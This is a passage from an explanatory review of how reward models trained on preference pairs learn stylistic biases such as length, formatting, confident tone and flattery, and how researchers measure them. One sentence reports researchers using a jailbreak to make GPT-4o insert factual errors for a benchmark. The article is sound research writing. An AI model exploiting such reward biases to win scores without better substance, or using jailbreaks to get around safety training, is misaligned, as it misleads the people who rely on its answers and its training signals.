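# Stylistic artifacts and implicit biases in reward models trained on preference comparisons

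## What is a reward model, and when does its preference for a style count as an error?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants use these scores to train the language models that generate text and to select among their outputs. The reward model learns to score from comparisons in which a person or another language model has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Better answers often differ from worse ones in length, layout and tone as well as in content, so the model can learn to reward those features too. Researchers call a feature an artifact, or a spurious feature, when it changes an answer's score without a corresponding change in quality. The features they have examined include length, bulleted lists, technical vocabulary, a confident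 tone and flattery of the user.

### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts with preference pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which labellers see a prompt and two answers and pick one. Each record in the data contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of stylistic bias, gives two answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The first is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The second makes the same three points in about four times as many words. Some of the extra words are padding, such as "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles, but others add information by naming jogging and cycling, resistance training, and a minimum of thirty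 minutes a day. If a labeller chooses the longer answer, the data record the choice but not the reason for it. The labeller may have wanted the advice about thirty minutes a day, or may only have found the longer text more impressive.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list human rankings, automatic checks against a known solution and the judgements of language models as sources of labels. One of the two datasets they used to train their own reward models consists of 270,000 verdicts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. If a reward model trained on such verdicts favours a style, it may be reproducing a preference of GPT-4o's that no human reader shares.

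To build the reward model, engineers usually start from an existing language model and swap its final layer, which would predict the next word, for a linear layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the parameters so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that one answer beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

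$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over the data:

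$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)\right]$$

If the two exercise answers start with equal scores, the formula gives the longer one a probability of 0.5, and the loss on the pair is 0.69. Once training raises the longer answer's score two points above the shorter one's, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the shorter answer scored two points higher instead, the loss would be 2.13.

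Scores of 1 and 3 fit the label as well as scores of 11 and 13, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state this more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution*, writing that comparisons determine the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. If an answer about exercise scores 3 and an answer about tax law scores 5, the scores therefore do not show that the second answer is better. Evidence of bias has to come from score differences between answers to the same prompt.

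### What developers do with the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name that has stuck even where the feedback comes from another model. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes an answer and the reward model scores it. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, so that training maximises

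$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their output probabilities lie, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta$ at 1, a two-point lead raises the odds of the longer exercise answer against the shorter by a factor of about 7. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the factor is about 55. The size of a score difference therefore matters in RLHF, and two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can still produce different policies.

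Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's parameters. The developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the user sees the top answer even if it leads by only a hundredth of a point. In rejection sampling, developers collect these top-scoring answers and train the next model on them. Others use the scores to filter existing datasets.

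### Benchmarks, judges and implicit rewards

Two benchmarks recur throughout the literature. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer that people have checked. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. RewardBench 2 compares one correct answer with three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. It covers factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties".

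The ties are questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. An arbitrary preference for "green" over "red" lowers the model's benchmark result, so this part of the benchmark is the most relevant to artifacts. In the other parts, accuracy doesn't show which feature of the right answer raised its score.

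Benchmark accuracy also predicts some uses better than others. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the results of best-of-N selection from 16 candidates. When they trained policies with 17 reward models under PPO, low scores identified the poor reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 69 produced policies of similar quality. Results dropped when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, regardless of the reward model's score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after RLHF.

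The same leaderboards often include two other kinds of scorer. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives an instruction to compare or grade answers. It commonly takes both answers at once and returns a verdict, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately, and its verdict can change with the wording of the instruction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The trained policy still contains an implicit reward,

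$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

in which the last term depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the starting model. Lambert and colleagues use this formula to test DPO models alongside ordinary reward models.

### When a preference for style is an error

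The longer exercise answer may deserve the two points, since someone who wants to take up exercise benefits from learning that half an hour of cycling is enough. Similarly, a list can make instructions easier to follow, and a physician may prefer the technical term. Calling a preference an error requires a standard for what the score should have been, and researchers have used several standards that do not always agree.

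Bharadwaj and colleagues take readers as the standard. They build counterfactual pairs, that is, two versions of one answer that differ as far as possible in a single feature, and collect three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The miscalibration rate is then the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree:

$$\text{Miscal}_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-\mathbb{1}[\text{majority prefers the altered version}]\,\Big|$$

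where $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the version with more of feature $p$ minus the score of the version with less. A strong preference can pass this test. The models in the study chose the list version in roughly nine cases out of ten, yet the reward models among them departed from the majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, because readers mostly preferred lists as well. The average rate of preference, which the study calls skew, can mislead in the other direction. A reward model and the human majority may each favour the flattering version in half of all pairs and still disagree on every one, if they favour it in different halves.

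This standard relies on human judgment, which can be biased. If people reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, a reward model that does the same has a miscalibration rate of zero. A majority of three people is also weak evidence when opinions divide, as they often do. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed.

It is easier to judge whether a style preference is an error when answers can be checked for correctness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests for length bias using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The paper pairs each problem with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). It then measures how often the reward model scores the correct answer above the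 incorrect one, first using the concise version and then the verbose one. If the two rates differ, length has affected how well the model recognizes correct answers. A higher rate with the verbose version suggests that the model rewards length, and a lower rate suggests that it penalizes length.

Fein and colleagues want length to cause no difference in reward when correctness is fixed, so that verbosity alone never makes a wrong answer win. They say they do not demand neutrality about length everywhere. The accuracy test is better at detecting whether verbosity makes a wrong answer win than whether length changes the reward for a correct one. For example, if a reward model gives 0 to the incorrect answer, 5 to the concise correct one and 3 to the verbose correct one, verbosity lowers the reward by two points, but the correct answer wins both times and the measured gap is zero.

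They set a different norm for expressions of doubt. A plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a plain wrong one. So "I'm not entirely sure" should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A reward model that ignored the phrase would satisfy the norm only by scoring the plain and hedged versions equally.

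The most general standard is a definition. Lamparth and colleagues start from a list of measurable features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as length or confidence, and a true reward $R$ that nobody observes directly. A feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, once one knows the prompt and all the other features on the list, knowing $\phi_i$ as well does not change the expected true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x,(\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big]$$

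Otherwise the feature is "structurally relevant". The expectation is taken over the audit data, the fixed set of answers on which researchers test the reward model, not over the answers a trained policy produces. A feature may therefore be spurious on one set of answers and relevant on another. Whether it counts as spurious also depends on the other features on the list, and preference data alone cannot fully establish this because they do not reveal $R$. In practice, as the paper concedes, anyone who sets out to remove a feature's influence has already declared it spurious.

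Whether a preference for longer answers counts as an error depends heavily on the standard chosen. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as a mixed case because longer answers can be more comprehensive, but length also correlates with hedging and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of correctness). Because comprehensiveness contributes directly to an answer's value, their definition generally classes length as structurally relevant. They accept that this errs toward leniency, since the definition classifies whole features and cannot separate the useful part of length from the rest.

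The three standards can give different results for the exercise pair, in which the longer answer scores two points higher. By the first standard, the two-point difference is an error if two of three readers prefer the short version, but not if two of three want the detail. Under the stated aim of the correctness standard, the difference is an error whatever readers prefer, because both answers are correct. The reward model would still pass that standard's test, provided that both versions outscore a false answer, such as one claiming that exercise weakens the heart. Under the formal definition, length is not spurious as long as longer answers in the audit data tend to give the reader more information. But it may become spurious if "number of useful facts" is added to the list of features, because extra words may add nothing to the true reward among answers with the same facts.

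Bharadwaj and colleagues use the longer answer as an example of verbosity, but it also contains useful advice. Testing why it scored two points higher would require a third version that keeps the thirty minutes, the cycling and the resistance training but drops the padding. If this version scored as high as the long answer, the information would explain the difference, whereas a score closer to the short answer's would mean that the padding explained most of it.

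## Why does training on comparisons teach style as well as quality?

Take 100 preference pairs in which nothing that a reward model can detect separates the better answer from the worse. Both answers may be equally good, or the difference may turn on a fact that the model does not know. Suppose that annotators nevertheless chose the longer answer in 65 of these pairs. All that training can still adjust is a weight $w$, which the model adds to the score of whichever answer is longer. The average Bradley-Terry loss on the 100 pairs is then

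$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-0.65\,\ln\sigma(w)-0.35\,\ln\sigma(-w)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(w)-0.65$, so the loss reaches its minimum where $\sigma(w)=0.65$, which gives

$$w=\ln\frac{65}{35}\approx 0.62$$

At this weight the loss is 0.647, compared with 0.693 at a weight of zero. The reduction is small, but training favors any change that lowers the loss, so the model can learn to reward length without anyone asking the annotators about it. In the exercise example, a weight of 0.62 would account for almost a third of the longer answer's two-point lead. A real reward model has no separate parameter for length. It computes the score from thousands of internal features, and several of them together can have the same effect as $w$.

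### Why more comparisons leave the weight in place

Collecting more pairs of the same kind makes the estimate of the weight more precise but no smaller. Its standard error falls from about 0.21 with 100 pairs to about 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate stays near 0.62 because annotators still choose the longer answer 65% of the time.

A more capable reward model could do without its weight on length. Suppose annotators always chose the answer with more useful facts, which was the longer one in the 65 pairs and the shorter one in the other 35. A model that recognises useful facts can predict all 100 choices without using length, but a model that can't recognise them keeps the weight of 0.62. The labels are the same in both cases and contain no mistakes, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

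Even a reward model that recognises facts can learn to reward length instead if the longer answer has more facts in every pair of the dataset. Giving two points for more facts then predicts the choices exactly as well as giving two points for greater length, or one point for each. These reward functions disagree only when a padded answer is compared with a short, informative one, and the dataset contains no such comparison. Drawing on earlier work, Lamparth and colleagues describe the learned reward as underdetermined whatever the sample size, so that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Unlike adding a constant to every score for a prompt, mistaking length for facts changes the differences between scores, including those between answers that a policy may write later.

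Real datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair of answers. If annotators compared every kind of answer with every other many times, the Bradley-Terry model would recover all the score differences, including those caused by the annotators' own preference for longer answers.

### How a reward model handles the exceptions

A weight of 0.62 favours the rejected answer in 35 of the 100 pairs. A large network can lower its loss on those pairs by memorising them individually. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured this memorisation on two human-labelled datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries scored answers by 21 language models. In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers from the same model.

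For each dataset the researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets, so that every pair served as training data 20 times and stayed out five times. They defined memorisation as the difference that training on a pair makes to the probability of the annotator's choice:

$$\text{CM}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_{\text{chosen}}\succ y_{\text{rejected}})\mid \text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_{\text{chosen}}\succ y_{\text{rejected}})\mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

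If the reward models give the choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 without it, memorisation is 0.5. The researchers then described each answer with 84 features, such as its complexity, politeness and emotional tone. They trained a small network to predict memorisation from these features and the datasets' own records on users and models. The predictions explained 39% of the variance in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

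Pairs with a longer or more complex chosen answer needed little memorising, because the reward models already scored that answer higher. When annotators had chosen the simpler answer, the models tended to rank the pair wrongly unless they had trained on it. In PRISM, the heavily memorised pairs often had a brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word. The models likewise generalised to pairs in which the chosen answer did what the user asked, but had to memorise those in which a refusal won. A reward model can therefore fit its training data well, including the exceptions, and still score new answers higher for being longer.

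Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, although one pass gave the best results on held-out pairs, so their models probably memorised more than a developer's would. The base model had only one billion parameters, but a smaller rerun with a three-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results. The researchers also did not alter answers to see what would happen, so their analysis shows only associations.

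An imbalance like 65 to 35 can come from annotators' tastes, differences between the models that wrote the two answers, or another model that supplied the labels. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and the pretrained model used as the starting point influences which one training produces.

### What annotators respond to

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched for annotators' preferences without deciding in advance which features to test. They turned each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such a list using only a few features, reduced each difference to about four of a possible 32. A language model described each feature in words. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each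 feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

The team applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, while a refusal lowered it by 31. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. On average, the few active features achieved about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing.

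Some of these preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's visitors liked an informal tone, the feature PRISM's annotators disliked most. Developers often pool such datasets, but a reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot satisfy both groups. Annotators also differ within a dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of those in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority.

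In the same dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators had good reason to reject those answers. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. However, a reward model trained on their choices may give lower scores to answers that stress sustainability even when a user asks about it.

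The regression finds features that correlate with people's choices, and a reward model can learn such a feature even if it did not cause those choices. For refusals, Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the labels. A reward model trained on LMArena data answered 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed up to 1,000 labels on pairs in which visitors had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2% and stayed about the same on the rest of the benchmark. The prompts, answers and base model were unchanged, so the labels alone had produced the bias against refusals.

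Annotators can also make mistakes, such as missing a false statement because it sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such mistakes by having one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 answers and another group mark errors in them. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors and contradictions of the user's own text lowered them much less.

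The researchers then had language models write 1,500 more answers under hidden instructions that made the tone assertive or cautious, or the language complex or simple. They checked a subset of 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without a tone instruction, although the researchers had found fewer. Across all the answers, rated assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. Hosking and colleagues do not claim to know the direction of influence, because readers may also perceive a good answer as more confident. The misjudged errors are stronger evidence than this correlation of a bias that a reward model can learn from the labels.

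### Differences between the models that wrote the answers

Annotators can express a preference only for features that differ between the answers they compare. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but Movva and colleagues found different kinds of features in the two datasets. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted for diverse values, and its answers differed mainly in content.

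A feature can also predict the label without any taste for it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap way of making preference data that needs neither annotators nor a judge. A larger and a smaller model from the same family answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer counts as the chosen one. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have some feature, such as a heading, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when both answers have it or both lack it, will identify the chosen answer with accuracy

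$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Say the larger model writes every chosen answer and the smaller one every rejected answer, and they use headings in 80% and 30% of their answers. Only the chosen answer has a heading in 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 6%. Picking the answer with a heading, and guessing when both or neither have one, is then right 75% of the time. If nothing else separates the answers, the best-fitting weight on headings is $\ln(56/6)$, or about 2.2, more than three times the length weight in the opening example. Adding more pairs does not remove this effect, because the same two models write every pair.

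Averages over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses hash marks more often than the smaller one in mathematics and less often in code. These differences may cancel out in the average, but a model in training can distinguish the two subjects and use a different shortcut in each.

Curci and colleagues compared several such model pairs with an existing dataset of answers written by many models and ranked by an LLM judge. The lengths differed as follows.

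| Chosen answer from | Rejected answer from | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | Same pool | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 44% | −8 |

If length were all that a reward model could detect, its best-fitting weight on length would be about 1.9 for the Gemma pair and about 0.2 for the judge-ranked data. The OLMo pairs have almost no length difference, but their answers differ in other ways. Using answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers by counts of 11 formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks, but not by length. They did this for two model pairs, an OLMo pair and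 one picked to show how extreme the effect can become. The classifier's AUC was 0.83 for one pair and 1.00 for the other. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 1.00 means that formatting alone separated the two perfectly.

The training results fit this explanation. Policies trained with DPO on data from a single pair of generators learned to order their training pairs about 27 points better than those trained on the judge-ranked data, but they did worse on benchmarks. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model gained 4.8 points on average from the judge-ranked data and lost 0.1 from the single-pair data. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, gave a better average than the single-pair data for three of the four policies tested, but the results stayed well below those from the judge-ranked data.

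The experiments tested the implicit reward of DPO, trained with a loss that corrects for length, rather than separate reward models. Curci and colleagues also did not test whether removing the formatting differences restored performance. But the accuracy formula describes the data, so it holds for any model trained on them. Adding more generators helps only with quirks that are unrelated to quality. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label no matter how many models contribute.

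Using PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote an answer was among the strongest predictors of how ordinary reward models treated it. The paper ranks identity first in one passage and the strength of the user's stated preference first in another. The reward models' input did not include the names of the 21 models, so the reward models had to identify them by style. They gave higher scores to answers from the models that people also tended to prefer. When a less favoured model had written the chosen answer, they often scored the rejected answer higher, unless the pair was in their training data.

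Reward models trained on Community Alignment, where one model wrote every response, showed a different sign of how the data was collected. Memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in these users' command of English or choice of topics, and conclude that the reward models had memorised something about the group through its prompts and preferences.

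### Labels from other models

A language model or a reward model can replace the annotator, as GPT-4o did in the RewardBench 2 work and ArmoRM, a reward model, did for part of the Skywork data. The arithmetic is the same as in the opening example. If the labelling model picks the longer answer in 65 of 100 doubtful pairs, the new reward model learns a weight of 0.62.

Consistent labels can increase the weight a reward model gives to length. Human annotators disagree with one another, so neither the longer nor the shorter answer wins nearly all the doubtful pairs. A labelling model that always settles doubtful pairs in favour of length would choose the longer answer in every one, and would make the same choices if asked again. No finite weight fits such data best, so the score difference would keep growing for as long as training continued. Even a faint preference for length could have this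 effect if the labelling model applied it whenever nothing else separated the two answers.

Curci and colleagues cite earlier findings that an answer's length and formatting influence LLM judges, as does the similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Because of this similarity effect, the label depends partly on which model wrote the answer. A judge that favours answers resembling its own output will pass that preference on to the reward model, which may then favour one developer's house style. However, the judge-ranked dataset in the table above has a milder length imbalance than the Qwen and Gemma pairs, so replacing people with a judge need not produce the worst data, particularly when the answers come from many models.

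Lamparth and colleagues point out that estimates of how much a reward relies on a feature depend on who labels the data, and they treat human and model labels separately. Verhoeven and colleagues used only human labels and leave open whether model labels would strengthen or weaken the shortcuts they found.

### The pretrained model underneath

When developers turn a language model into a reward model, they replace the output layer and keep almost everything else. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original model's leanings persist after this change. They compared ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. The prompts were 54 variations on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and its opposite, which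 asks for the worst thing. The candidate answers came from dictionaries that psychologists compiled to measure values in text. One dictionary contains words related to agency, meaning individual goals and abilities ("success", "freedom"), and to communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

When the question was positive, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between the groups in units of their spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group. In earlier work by the same team, the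 base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how differently reward models ranked words. Two models in that work came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

The researchers found the same split in the language models before any reward training, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the raw pretrained ones. To compare two language models directly, they gave each possible one-word answer the score

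$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

where $p$ is the answer's probability under the Gemma model and $q$ its probability under the Llama model. The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever produce from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, from one billion to 70 billion parameters. In the comparison between the smallest Gemma model and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the item that leaned furthest towards Gemma was the marker for bold type, ahead of "Love". The two models therefore also differed in formatting before anyone trained a reward model on them.

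To test whether preference data can override these leanings, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. On the 77,000 pairs of the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. When they trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the final gap was smaller with larger samples, and it took about 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together. The choice of dataset made little difference.

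That figure holds for one pair of base models and one contrast in values. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and after about 100,000 pairs it had not converged with either of the others. The gap was also large between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

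One-word answers about the greatest thing in the world are very different from the answers that chat assistants write, although the earlier work had found similar patterns in answers of several words. "Freedom" is also a valid answer, just as "green" is a valid answer when asked for a color of the rainbow. Still, the study shows that reward models trained on the same preference data can differ systematically in which answers they score highly.

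### How much each source contributes

These studies measure different things, and none varies all four sources at once, so their figures can't show what share of the artifacts each source causes. For length and formatting, the most direct evidence concerns the models that wrote the answers. Curci and colleagues raised the share of pairs with a longer chosen answer from 44% to 87% by changing only the two models that generated the answers, without using any annotators. A developer who controls how the answers are generated can therefore create a strong artifact or avoid most of it before anyone labels them.

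The effect of human taste is harder to isolate, although the largest effects that Movva and colleagues report are substantial. Their regression controls for length but not for which model wrote the answer. If stronger models use more headings, LMArena visitors who simply pick the better answer will also pick more headings, and the regression will attribute their choices to the headings. The tone experiment by Hosking and colleagues comes closer to isolating the annotators' taste, because the same models wrote the assertive and the cautious answers and the researchers checked the errors themselves. It provides evidence of a real human bias towards confidence, but it does not measure how much that bias affects a reward model's score.

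Labels from other models are hard to compare with human labels. The judge-ranked dataset had a small length imbalance, but it was compared with a rule based on model size, not with human labels for the same answers.

The base model probably matters most where the preference data give little guidance. Few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is greater than love, and the base model's influence on that question was still visible after tens of thousands of comparisons. Nearly every pair differs in length, so training has far more opportunity to overwrite an inherited length preference or create a new one. Christian and colleagues did not run their training experiments on length or formatting, so the figure of 100,000 pairs can't be assumed to apply to them.

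## How can one tell whether a reward model scores style or substance?

The cheapest test needs only a collection of answers and their scores. A program counts some feature of each answer, and the tester checks whether the scores rise with the count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and also counts paragraph breaks. For a feature $A$ that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, the tester compares average scores among answers to the same prompt:

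$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid A(y)=1\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid A(y)=0\big]\Big]$$

A positive result does not show that the feature raised the score, because answers with the feature may also be better. Suppose that 80% of long answers and 50% of short ones are correct, and that a reward model gives two points for correctness and none for length. Long answers then average 1.6 points and short ones 1.0, even though length does not affect the score. Confounding can also hide a bias. If the same model deducted 0.6 points from every long answer, the two averages would match and the test would miss the penalty.

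A tester who knew which answers were correct could compare the scores of long and short answers separately among the correct and incorrect ones. For open-ended prompts, the tester would need a trustworthy measure of quality, which is what developers train a reward model to provide. Rare features are also hard to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, consider the formula above but decide against it, partly because language models may almost never write an answer with the feature being tested.

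### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual pairs get around both problems by using the same answer twice. Wang and colleagues have a language model add or remove the feature. The bias strength of the reward model is the average difference in score between the two versions:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y^{A=1})-r(x,y^{A=0})\big]$$

If an edit changes only one feature, that feature must be the cause of the difference in score, but edits seldom change only one. Turning a paragraph into a list tends to remove the words that connected its sentences, and lengthening an answer adds either information or repetition. Any of these side effects could change the score by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore tell the rewriting model to keep the approximate length, style and tone, and they steer their search away from features that would need major changes. These precautions suit small features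 such as a stock phrase, but they largely prevent the method from testing length, which researchers have suspected for longer than any other artifact.

The paper uses rewriting models from three companies because their unintended changes should differ. GPT-5 mini, one of the three, also checked whether the rewritten answers had the intended feature. It found the feature in more than 90% of them for 16 of the 17 features tested, and in 77% for the last. When two rewriters edited the same answer, the resulting changes in score had a correlation of only 0.51 to 0.53. One rewriter's result therefore accounts for little more than a quarter of the variance in another's, so a single pair is weak evidence and conclusions have to rest on the average over many pairs.

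To check the method, the researchers measured how seven familiar formatting features affected scores from Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. On 512 varied prompts, bold type raised the score by 0.39 on average, emojis lowered it by 2.20, and lists made almost no difference. These results roughly match those Zhang and colleagues found for another reward model in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025). On 64 requests for how-to guides, however, lists raised the score by 2.30. An average over mixed prompts can therefore hide a strong preference that appears with only one kind of request.

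Counterfactual pairs show that lists raise the score of a how-to guide, but not whether they should.

### Crossing correct and incorrect answers with styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models score correct answers above incorrect ones. It gives the example of three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a box is both alive and dead until someone looks. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

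To test this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4o write both the correct and the incorrect answer to most prompts, so that the reward model could not tell them apart by a stronger model's style. For chat prompts, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to find a correct and an incorrect one. In the safety part, the better response is a refusal for the 284 harmful requests and a helpful answer for the 157 harmless requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

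Every answer then exists in three styles: GPT-4o's detailed original with Markdown formatting, a version with the same detail in plain text, and a concise summary. Pairing each style of the correct answer with each style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
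| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average accuracy over pairs in which both answers have the same style. The correct answer is the more elaborate one in Easy pairs and the less elaborate one in Hard pairs.

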